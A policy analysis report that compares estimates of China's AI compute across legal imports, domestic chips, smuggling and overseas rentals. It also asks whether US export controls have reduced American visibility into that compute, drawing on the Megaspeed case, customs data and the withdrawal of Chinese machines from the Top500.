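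A second ChinaTalk analyst instead estimated how much compute China would need to train its models and run them for users. He also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after they had finished, so the agreement is encouraging. But the second analyst admitted that his method was less precise and involved more guesswork, and two rough estimates can agree by chance.

### Chips that China bought legally

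Legal imports are the easiest to count, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. ChinaTalk puts them at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, an Nvidia chip that China could buy freely until October 2022. Nvidia sold A100s worldwide, so analysts have to guess China's share. As American rules tightened, Nvidia designed weaker chips specially for China, whose sales are much easier to trace.

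The most common of these weaker chips is the H20. China bought about 1.5 million of them, but they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because each performs relatively few calculations per second. But the H20 has unusually fast memory, which arguably makes it better than an H100 at running finished models for users. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that purpose, China's legal imports would rise from 460,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.7 million. So even with a perfect count of chips, people could disagree about how much compute they provide.

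Recent legal chip sales have added little to China's AI compute. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips have entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale in December 2025.

### Chips made in China

For Chinese-made chips, ChinaTalk used company reports and Epoch AI's sales estimates to estimate a total of 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei chips account for more than three quarters of that total.

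Analysts need to know which chips a company sold as well as how many. Alibaba's chip business, T-Head, had sold an estimated 470,000 chips, and Huawei had sold 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. But T-Head's chips came to 70,500 H100-equivalents and Huawei's to 499,000. Newer chips are not always stronger by this measure. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100, while Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, rate Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, at about half an H100.

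These ratings come from specifications, and laboratories may get less performance from the chips in practice. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI laboratories, in training a new model.

Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Each Huawei chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so they estimate Huawei's total compute output at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Epoch AI says the main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that an AI chip needs beside its processor.

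Large errors in estimates of Huawei's chip production would not change the comparison with Nvidia much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei will produce 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output still falls from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's output grows faster.

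### From a rooftop to a number of chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In November 2026 Cottier and Bye estimated its compute in five steps:

1. They bought high-resolution satellite images and looked for cooling equipment. AI servers use far more power in the same space than ordinary servers do, so they need much more cooling. Buildings in the northern part of the site had few cooling towers, and the researchers left them out. Four buildings remained.
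2. They identified the type, size and number of the cooling units and worked out how much heat the units could remove. Nearly all the power that computers use turns into heat, so this gave them the power that the computers could draw, which was 286 megawatts.
3. They checked which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed coloured ghosts around the fans, a sign that the fans were turning. They concluded that three of the four buildings were in use and that the fourth would open by December.
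4. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were on the market when each building opened, assuming four months between sale and installation. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs in the three working buildings.
5. They converted the chips into H100-equivalents. The 910Cs account for about 80,000, and the 910Bs add very little. The published total is 81,000, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

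That is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have about 12% as much.

Most of the uncertainty in the Horinger estimate probably comes from inferring the number of chips from the cooling equipment. The mix of chip models hardly matters, since the total would rise by only about 4% if all the 910Bs were really 910Cs. Doubt about the chips' performance ratings matters more, but it cannot explain the whole range. ChinaTalk's range for all Chinese-made chips comes largely from that doubt, and it runs from 38% below its estimate to 22% above. The Horinger range is wider, from 56% below to 74% above.

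The photographs do not show how many racks are full, how much of the cooling is spare, or how much power each chip needs once its share of the networking equipment is included. If the four buildings are the same size, the three working ones can draw about 215 megawatts, or 1.9 kilowatts for each of the estimated 113,000 chips. If each chip needs only 1.5 kilowatts, there is room for 143,000. The Horinger estimate accounts for only about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March, so sales figures can't rule out even twice as many chips there.

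Studying more sites this way would not soon produce a national total. Horinger holds less than 5% of the compute inside China, by ChinaTalk's figures, and Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or exceed it. Most of the rest is probably in smaller data centres or at unidentified sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counted only known machines, gave China 15% of the performance in its dataset and the United States about 75%.

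### Smuggled chips

Analysts cannot observe smuggling directly, so they start from known cases and guess how many others went undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) does this in two ways and estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first way is to follow chips as they leave legal supply chains. Indictments and news investigations describe diverted or missing chips totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of that total comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies smuggling. Epoch AI reduced the figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

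The biggest source of uncertainty is the share of smuggled chips that investigators have detected. If the known cases brought 100,000 chips to China, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%. Nobody has measured the rate for AI chips. Epoch AI considers both rates possible and takes 25% as its middle value, partly because investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud at roughly similar rates. This method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

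The second way is to estimate sales on China's grey market, where dealers offer banned chips fairly openly because selling them is not illegal there. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold in a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers, which gives a total of about 700,000 chips.

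Epoch AI averaged the two simulations, which produced a narrower range than either gave alone. The combined range may be too narrow, because the narrowing is partly a result of the averaging and the two methods use several of the same cases as evidence.

The published smuggling estimates are also not fully independent of each other. An earlier estimate that Grunewald co-wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk started from that figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the method. ChinaTalk's total is 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. It raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 solely because the Supermicro case became public.

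Further reports could change the estimates again. Grunewald cites an article in The Information, based on two people's accounts, which reported that one intermediary helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips to China. That is about half the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved by the end of 2025, though its estimate may already include some of these chips.

### What the customs records show

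Trade statistics offer a separate check, because two countries should record roughly the same amount of trade with each other. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

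The mismatch fits smuggling well. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025, so a smuggler has to mislead Malaysian officials but has less need to mislead Chinese customs. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (October 2026) reported that the exporters had declared the servers as electric components. If a shipment like that got through, it would be missing from Malaysia's server exports but could still appear among China's server imports.

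But trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. If a Malaysian-made server passes through Singapore, Malaysia may record a sale to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. Some of the servers may also contain no AI chips. The $3.2 billion mismatch is some evidence of large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, but it does not measure how much was smuggled. It would also miss any chips that took other routes or that smugglers mislabelled at both ends.

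Some restricted chips also appear in Chinese documents. C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records for them. It counted only chips identified explicitly in the documents and trade data, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips may be the largest of the four stocks. ChinaTalk estimates them at about 1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It started with known projects, such as a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It gave each project a range of possible sizes, then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. It also asked the four biggest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, but none would say.

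*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range. The lower limit, about 670,000, comes from reported deals. The upper limit, about 9 million, is roughly what remains after subtracting the compute that American laboratories rent. The actual figure is probably near the lower limit if the reports are accurate, but public evidence can't rule out a much larger one.

The US government was still looking into the question in 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips overseas. In November, the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access without giving a figure for the amount of computing involved, according to *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026).

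Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's middle figures give a similar share, 52%. Using the low ends of ChinaTalk's ranges for smuggled and rented chips, with the other two stocks unchanged, lowers the share to 37%, and using the high ends raises it to 70%. "Almost half" is therefore a reasonable summary of the evidence, but the true share could be much lower or higher.

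The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter limits on China's access to foreign clouds, forecasts that China's rented compute will reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. It estimates about 1 million for 2026, the same as ChinaTalk. It expects China's total from all sources to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. The forecast for rented compute has been widely repeated. The South China Morning Post reported it, and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news report, took it from there.

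The institute's total for 2026 is 1.8 million H100-equivalents higher than ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, even though the two agree on rentals. Growth since the spring explains only part of the gap, because Huawei's entire output for 2026 would add only about 0.8 to 1.1 million, depending on the mix of models. The rest probably comes from different estimates of smuggling or of the compute from Chinese-made chips.

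The forecast for 2027 may already be out of date, because it appeared in October 2026, before the new American rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. If Washington enforces the rule and refuses most licences, Chinese companies will rent less compute than the institute expected.

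### How official figures compare with later evidence

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. Later sales estimates make that figure look far too low. According to the data that Cottier and Bye use, Huawei had sold about 1.5 million 910Bs and 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and ChinaTalk reports that production began in early 2024. If Huawei sold only 200,000 in 2025, it would have had to sell the other 1.3 million in 2024 and the first three months of 2026.

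That is hard to believe. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn’t About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* cites a report that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs in 2024, which would leave about 1.1 million chips for a single quarter. Kessler was talking about production, and some of the chips Huawei sold in 2025 may have contained parts from earlier stocks. But as an estimate of how many Huawei chips Chinese companies would receive, his figure was probably several times too low. The American missile forecasts of the late 1950s, by contrast, were too high.

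Chinese official figures raise different problems. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) gives Beijing's goal for 2025 as 105 exaflops of AI compute (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a speech on China's National Data Administration's website that put the total at 1,590 exaflops by the end of that year, 15 times the goal. Either China built far more than planned or the two figures measure different things.

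How many H100s the official total is equivalent to depends on the precision of the calculations. An H100 performs about a thousandth of an exaflop with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. The official total is therefore equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit calculations, the usual convention in China, and 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit ones. The higher figure is close to ChinaTalk's estimates, which total 1.8 million inside China.

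### Does Beijing know the total?

The Chinese government should know the country's domestic chip production and legal imports better than any American analyst does. It can demand figures from Huawei and other chipmakers, and its customs service recorded the Malaysian servers that were missing from Malaysia's export data.

Smuggled chips are harder to track, even for Beijing, because they pass through many small firms. Grunewald gives the example of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. According to Chinese financing filings, which Moonshot disputes, it rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a firm owned by an online liquor seller. An official who surveyed only AI laboratories and cloud companies might miss the distributor.

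Chip owners also have reasons to keep quiet. Publicity could lead American investigators to their suppliers, and Beijing restricted imports of the H20 chip in 2025, so a company with foreign chips may not want its own government to notice them. Local officials, however, might overstate the capacity of their data centres so that they appear to meet targets. National totals can also count a half-used data centre as if it were full. Compute rented through foreign subsidiaries may not appear in domestic surveys.

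Outsiders cannot tell from the official total whether Beijing counted the smuggled chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents without them and 1.8 million with them. The official total, which is 1.6 million assuming 16-bit calculations, falls between the two estimates. Beijing probably has a better estimate than Washington of how much compute is in China, but it is unlikely to have an exact count.

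### Could the errors change who is ahead?

The table gives the main estimates in H100-equivalents.

| What the estimate covers | Source | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | ChinaTalk | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | ChinaTalk | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
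| Rented chips | ChinaTalk | 1 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Rented chips | *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | Probably near 670,000 | 670,000–9 million |
| All four stocks, spring 2026 | ChinaTalk | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |
| All four stocks, October 2026 | Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | 4.6 million | – |
| Official Chinese total, end of 2025 | Speech cited under ChinaTalk's article | 1.6 million (16-bit) | 0.8 million if 8-bit |
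| Horinger data centre | Cottier and Bye | 81,000 | 36,000–141,000 |

The United States has more compute than China at every point in ChinaTalk's range. Epoch AI put the world's stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents when ChinaTalk made its count, and a 72% share would give the United States about 14.4 million. That is eight times the low estimate for China, five times the middle estimate and three times the high one. Some of the chips that China rents belong to American companies, but even if we subtract 1.8 million from the American total to account for them, the United States has more than two and a half times the high estimate for China.

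Only the highest upper bound on rentals would put China ahead. If Chinese companies were renting 9 million H100-equivalents, China could use more than half the world's stock. To do that, they would have to rent nearly all the compute that American laboratories don't, mostly without anyone noticing.

The size of the American lead is much less certain, and it affects how much the United States could slow down. If American developers had eight times China's compute, they could set aside half of it for safety work and still have four times as much as China for everything else. If they had three times China's compute, doing the same would leave them with only one and a half times as much.

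## Do chip export controls reduce what the United States can see of Chinese compute?

When a Chinese company buys Nvidia chips legally, the sale leaves records. The seller has the order, and if the sale needs a licence, the exporter tells the US government who will use the chips and for what. The buyer may later ask for repairs or software support. A company that can't buy legally may use a smuggler or a front company, rent chips abroad, or buy Chinese ones, and American officials usually learn less about those deals. So the controls could reduce China's compute and also make it harder to measure.

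Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* describes the most common criticism of the controls, that they have backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry faster. One critic it mentions, Paul Triolo, would return roughly to the rules that applied before 2022. If the critics are right, the controls also reduce what the United States can see, because Chinese-made chips don't appear in any American company's accounts. The article rejects the criticism, and so does the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. FDD (2025) says that Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency came before the controls, which only began to take shape after 2019. In that case, Washington would have lost sight of some Chinese compute even without the controls.

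The companies in this debate have money at stake. Nvidia would gain from freer sales, but it could hardly argue that the controls push chips onto the black market while it was denying that smugglers had any. When Anthropic warned in 2025 of smuggling worth hundreds of millions of dollars, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales", according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and urged the US government that year to keep and strengthen the controls. The government also has a financial interest, since it takes 25% of Nvidia's revenue from some sales to China.

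### The supercomputers that China stopped listing

Supercomputers are the clearest case of lost visibility. The Top500 project ranks the world's 500 fastest every June and November, and owners take part voluntarily by running a standard test and submitting the result. *What you need to know about the Chinese supercomputer firms* (Meng and Chen) reports that China had 219 systems on the list in June 2019 and the United States had 116. *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that by November 2026 China had 18 and the United States had 163.

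| Date | US restrictions | Chinese machines on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Limits on sales of Intel processors | China holds first place and keeps it until 2017 |
| June 2019 | Blacklisting of five supercomputing organisations | 219 systems, but not the newest and fastest |
| 2021 | Blacklisting of seven more | The fastest new machines stay off the list |
| 2022 | Sweeping controls on AI chips, in October | A Chinese scientist says submissions have "halted indefinitely" |
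| 2023 | Tighter chip controls | China stops submitting |
| June 2026 | Controls still in force | A new machine, LineShine, enters in first place |

Accounts give different dates for China's withdrawal from the list of the world's fastest supercomputers, partly because it happened in stages. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) puts it in 2017, but China had more systems on the list in 2019 than in 2017, so that date can't be right for all its submissions. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) says it stopped submitting in 2023.

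Outsiders knew some things about the missing machines. By 2022 China had built prototypes of three exascale computers, meaning ones that reach an exaflop: OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and one from the company Sugon. Chinese scientists used the first two for research that competed for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, and their papers described the machines. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500, told Ling that these papers gave outsiders a general idea of the designs and capabilities (*US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*). But nobody outside China had the test results, and China's own list of its top 100 machines omitted the exascale ones.

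American pressure explains the withdrawal better than a habit of secrecy does. China held first place from 2013 to 2017, so its supercomputing centres were used to publicity. Dongarra's Chinese colleagues told him they were not permitted to submit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. The scientist who said in 2022 that submissions had stopped blamed "trade frictions" with the United States, as the South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* reported.

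Li and Perez report in *China ‘has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry’* that Chinese officials held back their newest machines before the blacklisting of June 2019, so the blacklisting can't have caused the first omission. The withheld machines could perform more than 200 million billion calculations per second, against 149 million billion for the fastest one listed. Li and Perez's anonymous sources said that Beijing did not want to inflame existing trade tensions, so the fear of further restrictions seems to have been enough to keep the machines off the list. The restrictions also made it harder for Chinese centres to buy parts for new machines, so not every missing entry was a hidden machine.

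LineShine's appearance on the TOP500 list suggests that China will disclose a machine when it expects to benefit. LineShine runs on Chinese processors, so Washington has no American parts to cut off, and its designers say they built it without public money. The processors can't be the whole reason for the disclosure, because OceanLight also used Chinese-designed processors and stayed off the list. Experts told Reuters that China probably wanted recognition for its chip design. The disclosure is still selective. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives the number of processor cores, the power use and the test scores, but The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* notes that the designers have not said who made the chips or by what process.

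Washington lost less information about AI from the withdrawal than the change in numbers implies. The main Top500 test uses high-precision arithmetic, which matters for simulating weather or nuclear weapons, while AI mostly uses lower precision. On a lower-precision test, LineShine comes fourth, with less than half the score of the American machine El Capitan. Most American cloud companies don't enter their AI systems in the Top500. The withdrawal is more useful as evidence that owners of powerful computers may stop reporting them if they think a report will bring more sanctions. The same fear could affect owners of AI chips.

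### Megaspeed's 136,000 chips

Chips can be hard to trace even when investigators know the buyer, as in the case of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. It bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. According to Grunewald, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025.

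According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company together with Singaporean police.

Late that year Nvidia audited Megaspeed's chips at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000, or 37% of the total. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one". Megaspeed denies smuggling.

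The second count is hard to accept without more detail. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that some equipment was still in boxes during Nvidia's visits, and that Nvidia's lawyer halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let staff inspect some of the boxes (IANS, *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*, 2026). Megaspeed still imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the block (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026).

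In late November, Bloomberg reported that regulatory filings tied Megaspeed to a data centre campus in China that held smuggled Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* (Deutscher, 2026) covers that report and a closed hearing on 1 December. In his prepared remarks, Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Under questioning, he acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had reached China, which he had previously denied. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), there were no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November.

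Even if all 50,000 missing chips had gone to China and each were equivalent to one H100, they would add less than 2% to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. Newer models would count for more, but still not enough to alter the comparison with the United States. The case is more useful as a test of what investigators can find out. They had the buyer's name, the supplier's records, customs data and a physical audit, but outsiders still can't tell where all the chips are. Most suspected smugglers have received far less scrutiny.

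Part of the failure lay in how Washington used what it knew. Commerce can require a licence for sales to a particular customer by sending the seller an "is informed" letter. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed, according to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026). A summary by House Republicans says Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. The controls had given both the government and the company a reason to collect information, but neither seems to have had all of it.

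### What enforcement brings to light

Supporters of the controls can point to a good deal of information that would not exist without them. The government has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since January 2025. The Wire China reports that court documents in a Texas case over about 7,000 chips named the Chinese company that wanted many of them. Two defendants in that case have pleaded not guilty. Cases like these also expose smugglers' methods. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes the messages in which smugglers arranged their deals.

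American pressure has led other governments to keep records too. Malaysia requires exporters of advanced American AI chips to get a permit and give 30 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers opened a shipment declared as computer parts and found 72 servers containing AI chips, The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports. Such records and inspections depend on other countries' willingness to help, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that Washington's frequent policy changes make it hard for allies to follow.

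The physical effects of the controls can also help analysts. FDD notes that Chinese companies using weaker chips need more of them, more power and larger data centres to match American performance. Large buildings with heavy cooling are easier to find in satellite photographs. Shortages of imported parts, such as high-bandwidth memory, should also let analysts estimate the most that Chinese chipmakers can produce. This method has a poor record so far, since the Commerce Department's upper limit of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025 was probably several times too low.

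Export controls on chipmaking equipment could reveal which Chinese factories can make advanced chips, if suppliers and officials checked where the machines ended up. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China is still the largest market for this equipment, and that gaps in servicing rules and verification let Chinese factories maintain restricted machines.

A rule also produces no records if officials don't enforce it. On 31 May 2026 Commerce told exporters that they needed a licence to sell high-end chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) infers that American firms may have sold an unknown number of these chips without licences for more than a year. The sellers should still have records of any such sales, so Commerce could ask for them.

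Outsiders know far more about China's AI chips in December 2026 than they did in September 2022. They now have the names of buyers, court files, mismatched customs figures, surveys of data centres and several estimates of the total. But much of this knowledge concerns a black market that the controls created. Before October 2022, a Chinese company that wanted Nvidia's A100 could usually buy it openly. Analysts have also worked much harder on the problem since then, and that effort would have improved their estimates of ordinary sales too. Washington probably knows less about where Nvidia's chips are than it would with the same analysts and no controls.

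### Did legal H200 sales restore visibility?

In December 2025 Washington began to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than any China could then buy legally. This provides a small test of whether buyers had turned to smugglers only because they had no legal source. If so, some of them should now appear in official records.

Some export controls have reduced what the United States can see of Chinese compute, but Washington can learn from a licensed sale who received the chips and something about who may use them. FDD (2026) reports that Beijing allowed Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance to buy H200s openly. The US government takes a share of the revenue, so it has a financial reason to count the sales. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes how the licences also require steps to keep some users, including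 those tied to foreign militaries, from using the chips remotely.

But relatively few chips arrive legally. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* puts reported licensed sales at 75,000 chips for ten companies, and Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had arrived by November 2026. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so 40,000 of them are roughly 1.4% of ChinaTalk's total. Legal deliveries would have to be about 11 times larger to replace all the smuggled chips in that total.

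Even then, smuggling might continue. FDD says that legal sales add to smuggling rather than replace it. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), attributes smuggling partly to the fact that American chips outperform those that Chinese laboratories can buy legally. CNAS made that argument in 2025, before the H200 sales, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips outperform the H200 and are still banned. The H200 sales are too small to show whether much larger legal sales would drive smugglers out of business.

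Larger sales would let Washington see more of China's compute, but they would also increase it. Suppose the controls had never existed and China had openly bought enough chips to have 6 million H100-equivalents. Washington would know that figure fairly well, but the American lead would be only 2.4 to one, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the world total. With the controls in place, the lead is still three to one at the top of ChinaTalk's range for China's actual compute. So a government that assumed the worst about China's hidden chips would still believe in a larger lead than one that could count every chip in this example. Better visibility makes the perceived gap more accurate, but it doesn't help the leader to be careful if the gap itself shrinks.

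### Checks on where chips are and who uses them

Washington could also try to recover information by checking the chips already sold, without selling more. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the company is also setting up a national security team.

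The software estimates a chip's position partly from how long messages take to travel. A signal in optical fibre covers about 125 miles in a thousandth of a second, so if a message takes two thousandths of a second to go from a server in a known place to a chip and back, the chip can't be more than about 125 miles away. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not which of several nearby warehouses it is in.

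The check has other limits:

- It covers just over 100,000 chips, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports. That is about 2% of the AI chips that Nvidia is likely to make in 2026.
- Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.
- A chip must be switched on and running the software. A chip that sits in a box, or that a smuggler keeps offline, sends no signal, so the check can show that it is missing but not where it went.
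- It applies to cloud companies, while Nvidia sells most of its processors to server makers, which then supply the data centres. Huang told senators that this makes it hard to follow each chip after sale, according to InternetUA's *Глава Nvidia визнав, що компанія не може відстежувати всі продані ШІ-чипи* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

A registry that recorded every change in a chip's ownership could fill some of these gaps. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes one, along with a larger budget for the Commerce bureau that enforces the controls. After the hearing of 1 December, Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was still complaining that the administration had not adopted new rules against chip smuggling.

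Washington has gone further in regulating rented chips. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* noted growing interest in Congress in restricting remote access, while the administration was reopening H200 sales. Commerce's 19 November licensing rule on data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies works partly as a customer-identity check, because exporters must know who will rent the chips to tell whether they need a licence. But the rule informs Commerce only about the deals that exporters submit, and a Chinese company might still rent through a firm that hides its ownership.

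Congress may soon find out how much the government already knows. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has asked the Commerce Department for every "is informed" letter it has sent since January 2025 and told it to keep its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Supermicro. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December.

### Which chips the controls have hidden

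The controls have reduced what the United States can see of smuggled chips more than of any other part of Chinese compute. ChinaTalk's high estimate of smuggled chips is nearly seven times its low estimate, while for legal imports the high estimate is 1.4 times the low one. Without the controls, many of the same buyers would probably have ordered from Nvidia or its partners, and the chips would have appeared in sales records. This loss of visibility is large, since smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute by Epoch AI's estimate.

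The controls have slightly improved what the United States can see of legal imports, because the chips Nvidia designed for China are easier to trace than the A100s it sold there earlier, and the H200 needs a licence.

Estimates of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are also uncertain, with the high estimate three times the low one, but the controls have not stopped the US government from investigating these chips. Many are in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and some belong to American companies. The operators know or can find out who their customers are, and the US government can demand this information from American operators. It was still mapping the rentals in August 2026, almost four years after the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to rent abroad. If those companies had bought the same chips and installed them in China, the US government would have better sales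 records but less power to inspect the chips or cut off their users.

It is harder to judge how controls affect what the United States can see of Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's high estimate is twice the low one, mainly because analysts disagree about how the chips perform. Controls give Huawei and its suppliers a reason to hide what they make and how, and LineShine's designers kept quiet about those details. But Beijing was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2019, and a government that considers chips a matter of national security would probably keep some of this secret anyway.

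## How accurately do China and the United States judge the gap between their AI models?

The United States has several times as much AI compute as China, but its best public models are only months ahead. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to nine months, depending on the test.

Most analysts measure the lead by taking a Chinese model's score on a set of benchmarks (standard tests for AI), finding the first American model that scored as well, and counting the time between the two releases. The best Chinese models are usually open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the best American ones are closed. Analysts therefore often compare open models with closed ones and treat the result as a comparison of the two countries, though some open models, such as Amazon's Ergo, are American.

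### The main estimates

The lowest recent estimate of the gap comes from a general index that combines many kinds of test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. Its score of 337 was a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

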